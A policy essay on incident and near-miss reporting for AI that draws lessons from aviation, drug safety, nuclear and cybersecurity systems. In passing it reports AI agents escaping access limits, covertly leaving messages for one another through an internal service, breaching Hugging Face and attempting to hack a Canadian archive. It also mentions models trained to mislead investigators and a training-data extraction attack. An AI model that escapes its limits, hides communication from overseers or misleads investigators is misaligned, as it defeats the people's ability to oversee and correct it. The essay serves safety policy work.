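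Yorio and Moore tested the idea on 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012, checking whether a mine that had more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Each additional near miss raised the odds of a death by 8%, or by 2% after adjusting for the mine's injuries and hours worked. Ten extra near misses would roughly double the odds on the first estimate and raise them by 22% on the second. A permanently disabling injury was a much stronger predictor, multiplying the odds by 6.6 before the adjustments and 1.37 after. Less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths after the adjustments.

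The near misses in this study were events that US mines have to report even if nobody is hurt, such as unplanned roof falls, gas explosions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. The results support paying attention to events in which a serious hazard got out of control, but they give little reason to count every minor mishap.

Direct comparisons also give some support to the idea that near misses and accidents share causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses involving Dutch trains that had passed stop signals. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) found qualified support in 16 serious French aviation incidents. It suggests that near misses and accidents may still differ in how contributing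 and protective factors affect one another.

For AI, the counterpart of a roof fall is an agent that gets past a limit on its access. One of OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026, about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. There is no good evidence that a chatbot's everyday factual errors predict that kind of failure, and collecting them all would make the useful warnings harder to find.

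Near misses outnumber accidents, but the ratio depends on the definition. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Michigan Public (2025) reports that airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times during 944,179 commercial operations at Reagan National airport, near Washington, from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. An airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, so the ratio of near misses to collisions could be 15,214 to one or 85 to one.

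### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run it. NASA began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. NASA doesn't let the system's analysts or managers hold jobs with the FAA or an airline.

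FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else sends NASA an account of what happened. An identification strip on the form holds the reporter's contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names included.
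3. If a report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove any other identifying details, put selected reports in a public database and destroy the originals.

The FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it learns about the event another way, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must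 also have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection from sanction can be narrower than pilots expect. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB agreed that a pilot had not acted deliberately but ruled that the conduct was not "inadvertent" either, so the pilot lost the protection.

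NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. It now generally gets over 10,000 a month, although it got only 8,846 in February 2026. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports go into the database. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to establish, and NASA itself calls it "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same fifty years, and there is no control group to isolate the system's effect. Some small repairs are easy to trace. After an alert in 2023, for instance, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA also says the system contributed to the rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

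Protection also doesn't guarantee participation. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and Wei and Heim report that some left because they thought it was ineffective. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) reports that a voluntary programme for US Air Force transport crews received 688 reports in fiscal year 2024 and was on course for 543 in 2025. The totals alone don't show whether flying became safer or crews became less willing to report.

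### When nobody acts on the reports

The Washington collision killed 67 people despite years of reports. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but didn't analyse them enough or take timely action. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic staff. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary system that the FAA "could have used any time".

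Part of the explanation, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, is that the FAA mostly reviewed the events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. An NTSB investigator also said that staff feared retaliation, and that managers discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad". Some FAA employees were afraid to report even though the US had one of the world's best-known systems for protecting people who do.

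Organisations may also take the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines improved after accidents, including those of other companies, but improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious (The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). In related research quoted by Schneier in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards.

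The weakest part of the case for near-miss reporting in AI is that a report does not ensure a response. OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' unusual activity weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so a reporting system would have helped only if somebody had then had to act. NASA can send alerts but cannot order repairs. A reporting system for AI could require any developer that receives an alert to reply within a fixed time and explain what it will do, much as the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days.

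### Hospitals and nuclear plants

Pilots report near misses as individuals, but in US healthcare the main legal protection covers an organisation's analysis. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, which collects them from many hospitals and advises on prevention. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged, so patients' lawyers generally can't obtain it or use it in court. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or other documents that the hospital keeps for other reasons, and a judge can allow disclosure in some criminal cases.

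Hospitals have tried to extend the privilege. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at a Florida hospital, her family sued and asked for its incident reports. The hospital argued that many were privileged because it had put them in its patient safety system. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that they were not, because state law required the hospital to keep them.

In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 80% of hospitals that use these organisations said that the feedback had helped to prevent harm. That figure reflects the hospitals' opinions, not a measured fall in injuries.

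The nuclear industry had a case similar to the TWA crash. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water before they found the fault. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and the reactor core partly melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators.

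US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include experts from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years, grade it and discuss the results privately with the plant's executives. The institute also sends its members accounts of failures and near misses. Operators around the world founded a similar association in 1989, after Chernobyl.

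Nuclear companies accept these inspections partly because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and partly because their shared insurer takes the grades into account. AI developers may have a similar interest in preventing one another's disasters, but they compete for the same customers far more directly than the electricity companies of 1979 did. The grades are also secret, so people who live near a nuclear plant can't see how it scored, though this is easier to accept because a separate public regulator has its own inspectors.

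### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to two simplified systems, one for learning and one for accountability.

| Dimension | System for learning | System for accountability |
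|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent future events | Make those responsible answer for past ones |
| Who reports, and to whom | Workers, users or companies, to a body that can't punish them | Mostly companies, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mostly safety | Safety, security or violations of rights |
| Level of risk | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Enforcement | Usually voluntary | Usually mandatory |
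| Anonymity | Anonymous or confidential | Regulator knows who is reporting |
| Action afterwards | Share lessons | Audit, fine or order changes |

The two purposes call for different choices in nearly every row of the table, which helps explain why one system rarely serves both. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them, which is consistent with the NTSB's account of the FAA.

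Accountability systems are still worth having. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

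AI developers could therefore be legally required to report serious incidents to a regulator, and could report near misses confidentially to a body with no power to punish. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily. AI companies compete more intensely and have almost no unions to help run such a programme, and AI harms involve many more industries.

### Who needs protection when an AI system fails?

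A promise to forgive reporters' own mistakes would be of little use to employees who report an AI agent's failures. The record of what the agent did sits in a company's logs, and the employee who finds it may have had nothing to do with the failure but can embarrass the employer by reporting it. A pilot who descends too early, by contrast, may be the only person who knows why it happened and could lose a licence for admitting it.

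| Reporter | What they may know | What they risk | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The full logs, the cause and whether the repair worked | Fines, lawsuits and loss of trade secrets | Limits on how regulators and courts can use the report |
| Employee | Events or warnings that the company ignored or kept secret | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement | A ban on retaliation and an anonymous channel |
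| Outside researcher | Flaws that testing reveals | A blocked account or legal action | Permission to test and report in good faith |

Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of crews use the same airports, so a report about a misleading chart could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a reader could often guess the company from the tools or test methods in a report. To prevent this, the body that receives the reports may have to delay publication or combine several cases.

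### Safe harbours and the case against them

The least controversial proposals for safe harbours (legal protection for those who report) would cover outside researchers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that developers' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour like the one outside cybersecurity testers have.

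The safe harbours that GovAI recommends would go further by protecting developers. Wei and Heim report that 72% of doctors in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but without that protection, companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, which leaves less to learn from.

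The main objection is that such a law could protect negligent developers. Suppose a developer knows that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files and sells it anyway. After the agent wipes a customer's accounts, the developer files a report and claims that its analysis is privileged. The customer may then struggle to prove that the developer knew about the fault.

The law can avoid much of this problem by protecting the report but not the underlying facts. Congress did this in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Courts cannot admit as evidence a company's report or documents created solely to prepare it, but the law doesn't shield other records. In the case of the agent that deleted files, the customer's lawyers could still demand the logs, test results and any earlier emails about the fault under a similar law.

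The law could also withdraw protection from a company that destroys evidence, lies in its report or knowingly leaves a dangerous fault in place. A time limit would stop companies from waiting to see whether anyone else found out. If the FAA's ten-day limit had run from detection, Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police would have been a day early, and OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach would have been at least 19 days late. The rule requiring five years without a violation would make less sense for a large developer, which could lose its protection after one minor finding. A better rule would deny protection for a second event with the same cause if the company had not seriously tried to fix that cause.

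Even a careful law would deprive some victims of useful evidence. The safe harbour would keep out of court the document in which engineers admit what they should have done, which may be the clearest proof of negligence. That loss seems acceptable for near misses, which usually leave nobody to compensate. Once someone has suffered serious harm, the victim's claim should normally come first. ASRS protection in aviation similarly excludes accidents.

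### Whistleblower protection for AI workers

A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing or a danger that an employer is not dealing with, often against the employer's wishes. A near-miss report may describe an honest mistake without accusing anyone. NASA (2017) states that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. In AI, people who make either kind of report need protection, because a company may decide not to report a near miss that its own staff consider serious.

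In 2024 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about the technology. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares in it. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier AI developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a violation or danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation.

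The law covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and many ordinary engineers. Before the law passed, Bommasani and colleagues noted that covering contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but a near miss may not break any law.

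The EU protects a wider group, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. People can report directly to the authorities, but they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers, including a company's failure to respond to a substantial threat to public safety.

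SB 53 might not have protected an engineer who noticed OpenAI's agents leaving notes for one another in May 2026 and reported it. The engineer's job might not have involved assessing catastrophic risks, nobody had been hurt, and the danger only became clear in July. California could extend protection to any worker, including a contractor, who reports in good faith that an agent has bypassed its developer's limits. Large developers already have to run an anonymous reporting channel, so opening it to more people should add little burden.

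## Pooling reports and sharing the lessons

Someone who reports that an agent has escaped its limits tells one company or office. Other developers whose systems have the same weakness learn nothing unless somebody passes the lesson on. Other airlines likewise learned nothing from the crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974.

### What each audience needs

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. These audiences make different decisions, so a report written for one often won't suit the others.

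| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority | Whether to investigate, warn others or order changes | Names, dates, harm and preserved evidence | Very little |
| Other developers | Whether their own systems have the same weakness | The technical cause, signs to search for and the repair | Names of users and customers |
| The public | Whether to trust a product, and whether anyone is fixing it | What happened, whom it affected and when each party knew | Private data and working attack instructions |

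After the Hugging Face breach, for example, an authority would have wanted OpenAI's logs. Another developer wouldn't have needed them, but would have wanted to know that agents had used an internal software service as a message board, so it could check its own services for similar messages.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns against mixing these channels. It argues that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. It also thinks voluntary exchange suits near misses better than formal reporting. Relying on voluntary exchange would be convenient for its members, but governments might never hear of events such as the internet connection that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

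Arnold and Llerena (2026) worry in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reports will reach an office with little power and stay there. Some state laws restrict how officials may share what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use, although federal agencies are often better placed to act on it. Officials can share information while keeping it confidential. The EU AI Act, for instance, allows European authorities to exchange information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

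### How medicines regulators find a signal

Drug regulators have long had to work with incomplete reports. In the US, manufacturers must report adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Analysts search the reports for signals, which are patterns unusual enough to deserve investigation.

One common method, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares an effect's share of one product's reports with its share of all other products' reports. Suppose the regulator has 100 reports about one drug, of which 20 mention liver damage, and 1,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 50 mention it. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of reports about the drug with and without the effect, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for all other drugs, then

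PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/100) / (50/1,000) = 4.

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis, who described the method in 2001, suggested investigating when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and a chi-squared test gives at least 4. The test measures how far the numbers differ from what chance would produce. Here it gives about 32, so the drug qualifies for investigation.

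The reports don't show how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that it is four times as likely to damage the liver. The 20 known cases would be 2% of users if 1,000 people took it, but two in a million if 10 million did. There are probably many more cases. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases.

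If people under-report all of a drug's effects equally, the ratio stays the same, but publicity can make them report one effect much more than others. If a television programme about the drug and liver damage prompted 30 more reports of liver damage, 50 of the drug's 130 reports would mention it and the ratio would rise to 7.7. Improving a product can also raise the ratio. If the manufacturer replaced a coating that upset people's stomachs, and 60 of the original 80 reports of other effects disappeared, the ratio would rise to 10 without any change in liver damage.

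A high ratio also doesn't prove that the drug caused the liver damage, because doctors might prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already failing. Investigators therefore read individual reports, check whether the damage began after the first dose, and look for data on everyone who took the drug.

The same calculation could work for AI, with a model version as the product and an action such as deleting files without permission as the effect. It would have the same distortions. For example, a chatbot in the news would attract extra reports. But AI investigators would have an advantage at the next stage. If they had the full conversation, they could run the same prompt a thousand times on a saved copy of the model. A parent's report that "the chatbot told my son to stop his medicine" could add to the count, but it wouldn't contain enough detail to rerun the exchange.

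### Sentinel and the missing denominator

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system, later called Sentinel, that could look for harm without waiting for reports. It began as a pilot in 2009 and became fully operational in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. A coordinating centre sends them all the same query, such as how many new users of a drug later went to hospital with bleeding. They run it locally and mostly return summary counts. The records include patients who took the drug without any trouble, so analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs.

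After the US approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for it than for the older drug warfarin. In 2012 an analysis using the Sentinel pilot found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Doctors may have been more likely to report bleeding with a new drug than with one whose risks they had known for over 50 years. But in 2014 a larger FDA study of older patients found that dabigatran caused fewer strokes and deaths than warfarin but more bleeding in the stomach and intestines. Knowing how many people took a drug removes one source of error, but a study can still miss a real difference.

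A public body could send the same classifier to every AI developer. Each developer would run it on the previous month's conversations and report how many it checked and how many the classifier flagged, without sharing the conversations themselves. Differential privacy could protect small counts.

This would be harder to trust than Sentinel, because a developer would be searching for its own failures, while an insurer has little reason to hide a drug's side effects. Someone independent would need to check that the developer ran the approved program on complete logs. The results would also leave out any conversations the developer had deleted or never stored.

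### Which reports to require and which to invite

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Developers know most about their systems' failures but may have strong reasons to hide them, so a purely voluntary system would miss serious events. But a broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial and inconsistent reports. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. Voluntary reports from users and deployers would add failures that the developer can't see, without legally requiring everyone who uses AI to recognise and document incidents.

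The paper compares 11 US reporting systems. It classifies four as voluntary, three as mandatory and four as a mix of the two. This shows that mixed systems are practical, although the comparison doesn't measure whether they prevent more harm.

The proposed duty is narrow but broader than California's. It would cover security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified even though nobody was hurt. Gailmard and colleagues propose that regulators start with a short list of reportable events, revise it regularly and use existing reporting systems where possible. For example, a hospital would report a faulty AI medical device to the FDA, as it does for other devices.

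Others think a short list would miss too much. Dixon and Frase, in a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, conclude that limited reporting frameworks are inadequate. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase would require reports of all incidents and near misses. Some harms look trivial one at a time, such as the shopping assistant's invented $3 errors. Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that attention to severe events could favour speculative harms over existing ones such as bias. A narrow reporting duty still seems the better start, provided that analysts also look for patterns in the voluntary reports, because otherwise nobody would connect the million small losses.

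### Public incident databases

Several public collections record AI failures, but their editors work mostly from news stories and outsiders' reports because they cannot see developers' logs.

| Collection | Main sources | How it organises cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports and public submissions | Groups reports of the same event and offers several classification schemes |
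| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News outlets | Uses the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions and published accounts | Includes events that could have caused harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Cases from the AI Incident Database | Classifies causes and sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains |

The AI Incident Database passed 1,000 numbered incidents in 2025. A year earlier, Shaffer Shane wrote in *AI incident reporting* that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. The difference comes largely from how people collect and group cases. Adding the MIT tracker's total to the AI Incident Database's would count the same events twice.

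None of these totals measures how often AI fails. If recorded incidents rose by 50% in a year in which people used AI three times as much, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by half. Totals also depend on what volunteers and journalists report. The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard, so a few enthusiasts can push up the count. A deepfake of a celebrity will almost certainly be recorded somewhere, but a case of someone quietly following bad medical advice may never be. Categories are also difficult to compare, because nobody has applied any one classification scheme to the whole database.

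The database is more useful as a catalogue than as "the world's standard measure of AI harms", which is what its founder, Sean McGregor, calls it. A team about to release a companion chatbot can look up how earlier ones failed and test for the same problems, but it can't learn from the database how common they are.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that companies and governments have not pooled their incidents as he had hoped. Companies fear that a candid record of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He suggests governments start with security incidents, which they have more experience handling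 and which cause less political conflict.

This advice is realistic, but its benefits are limited. When lawyers turn lessons into one company's internal requirements, other companies don't learn from them. A government that starts with security would learn about break-ins long before it learned about dangerous medical advice.

### Confidential exchange among companies

Companies can give one another technical details that they would not publish. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to do so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first stage. They may exchange information about three subjects:

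- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

The agreement lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a new jailbreak may use it to improve its filters or tests, but not to gain a commercial advantage.

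Computer security has used similar arrangements since the late 1990s. Companies in industries such as banking and healthcare exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels messages by how widely they can be shared. Red messages are for named recipients only, amber ones can circulate within recipients' organisations where needed, green ones can go to the wider security community and clear ones can go to anyone. A bank can therefore share the signs of an attack without telling the public that it was a victim. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a centre of this kind for AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues welcome the idea but want the government to collect reports of harm as well.

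Aviation companies also pool data from ordinary operations. Since 2007 the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme has combined airlines' flight data and staff safety reports with the FAA's own records. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed. An airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but not with a named competitor. An airline that flies to an airport once a day might dismiss one odd warning there, but the pooled data could show that 50 crews had received the same one.

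If only two frontier developers contributed to an AI pool, each could subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's. Including companies that deploy models as well as those that train them would make it harder to work out any one company's figures, and would provide more information about how models are used in practice.

### Competition law

Companies that talk regularly about safety could also use those meetings to fix prices or agree to hold back products, so their lawyers are cautious. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had to be careful even in discussing how to detect distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The members had not discussed how to counter distillation.

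Cybersecurity had the same problem. In 2014 US competition authorities announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. Their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, so Congress added an explicit exemption in 2015. That exemption doesn't cover the newer risks from AI.

A bill introduced in July 2026 would give AI companies a similar but narrower protection. According to a summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address risks listed in the bill. Price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. The listed risks include a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, so an exchange about escaped agents might qualify, but one about a chatbot that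 gives bad medical advice probably wouldn't.

Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026.

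It is hard to tell how much competition law prevents. The Just Security article describes it as a central obstacle, but was written by people who also advised on the bill. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* concerns a request for a much broader exemption, which would let companies slow development together.

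Clear guidance from the competition authorities would probably be enough to let companies exchange lessons from incidents, since describing how an agent escaped doesn't directly restrict competition as an agreement to delay products does. Companies would still have other reasons to stay silent, such as lawsuits and embarrassment.

### What companies have actually shared

The Forum says its exchange produced "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies in the first year, but its brief gives no examples. Outsiders therefore can't tell which lessons the companies shared, or whether a warning has ever prevented an incident. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and all smaller developers are outside the Forum.

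The evidence for public disclosure is better. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly identified incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach while reviewing its old records. A published account can evidently prompt other companies to look for incidents of their own, though it is less clear how many changed their systems as a result. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations after some of these incidents produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer important questions.

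Companies have also published details of attacks on their models. Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google released similar reports. A competitor can use such figures to judge the scale of the problem, but it would need details of the accounts and networks used to block the same people.

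### When no developer holds the logs

When an incident involves an open-weight model, there may be no complete record to share. Matias and Zhang, writing for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticise New York's RAISE Act for defining frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A small model with access to powerful tools can also be dangerous. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The models ran locally, so their developers would have had no logs of an attack.

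Matias and Zhang propose judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it, and collecting reports from every company involved in deploying the agent. A hosting company might have the requests, a small business might have the customer complaints, and a victim might have the message or file that the agent sent. Each could hold part of the explanation for an incident without knowing about the others.

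Suppose a dental practice uses an agent built on an open-weight model to manage appointments, and the agent cancels a week of bookings. The practice has no safety team, so it needs a short form that asks for the model's name, the company hosting it, the agent's tools, the date and what happened. If possible, the practice should add a hash of the weights, which would help investigators match reports about identical copies. The form should also ask the practice to save its logs. Staff should not rely on the agent to write the report, since Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators.

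New York's new system will accept reports from the public, but only of critical safety incidents. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the report must explain why the event qualifies. The dental practice's problem wouldn't qualify, and many people would struggle to explain why a more serious event qualified. Matias and Zhang recommend making reporting cheaper and developing common standards for reports.

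Outside researchers can also find events that nobody has reported. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce discovered apparent attempts by AI agents to hack Library and Archives Canada, which took place on May 28 and June 9. Transluce told the Canadian government on September 28, 111 days after the second attempt. The government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. The tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but the lab could not confidently identify who ran these agents. Outside researchers can make up for some missing logs, but without reliable agent identifiers they may not know whom to warn.

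Researchers who find a weakness before it causes an incident can use coordinated disclosure, telling the developer privately and allowing time for a repair. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government helped set up a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre contacts the companies affected by a software flaw and normally publishes the details after 45 days.

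AI researchers have copied this practice. In 2023 a team found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reveal passages from its training data, including personal information. The team told OpenAI in August and published the method 90 days later. OpenAI could change its service in that time, but no publisher can fix every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Researchers who find a flaw in such a model should therefore warn major hosting companies as well as the publisher, and the publisher should keep a public list of known flaws that small deployers can check.

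### Whether shared reports teach attackers

A clear explanation of how a safeguard failed can also help someone defeat it. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, and people who learn that an attack is possible may start looking for similar ones.

Delay works well when somebody can repair the flaw before publication. With open-weight models, it mainly gives hosting companies time to add filters.

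Companies can also redact the details an attacker would need. For example, a company could report that an agent reached the internet through an internal software service, so that other developers know where to look without getting a working exploit. But companies could also redact facts that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. For some purposes, companies can share hashes of suspicious prompts instead of the text. Another company can find exact matches by comparing them with hashes of prompts in its own logs, although an attacker can avoid a match by changing one word.

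Tiered access gives each group the detail it needs. Investigators might see the full exploit, affected developers the parts they need to fix it, and the public a summary. But every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, so the most dangerous details should go to very few people. If 20 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

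Too much secrecy also does harm. Arnold and Llerena found that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, had publicly raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach. Instructions for making a weapon may need to stay secret permanently, but the dates when a company detected an incident and warned the people affected will rarely help an attacker. A company that withholds those dates should have to explain why.
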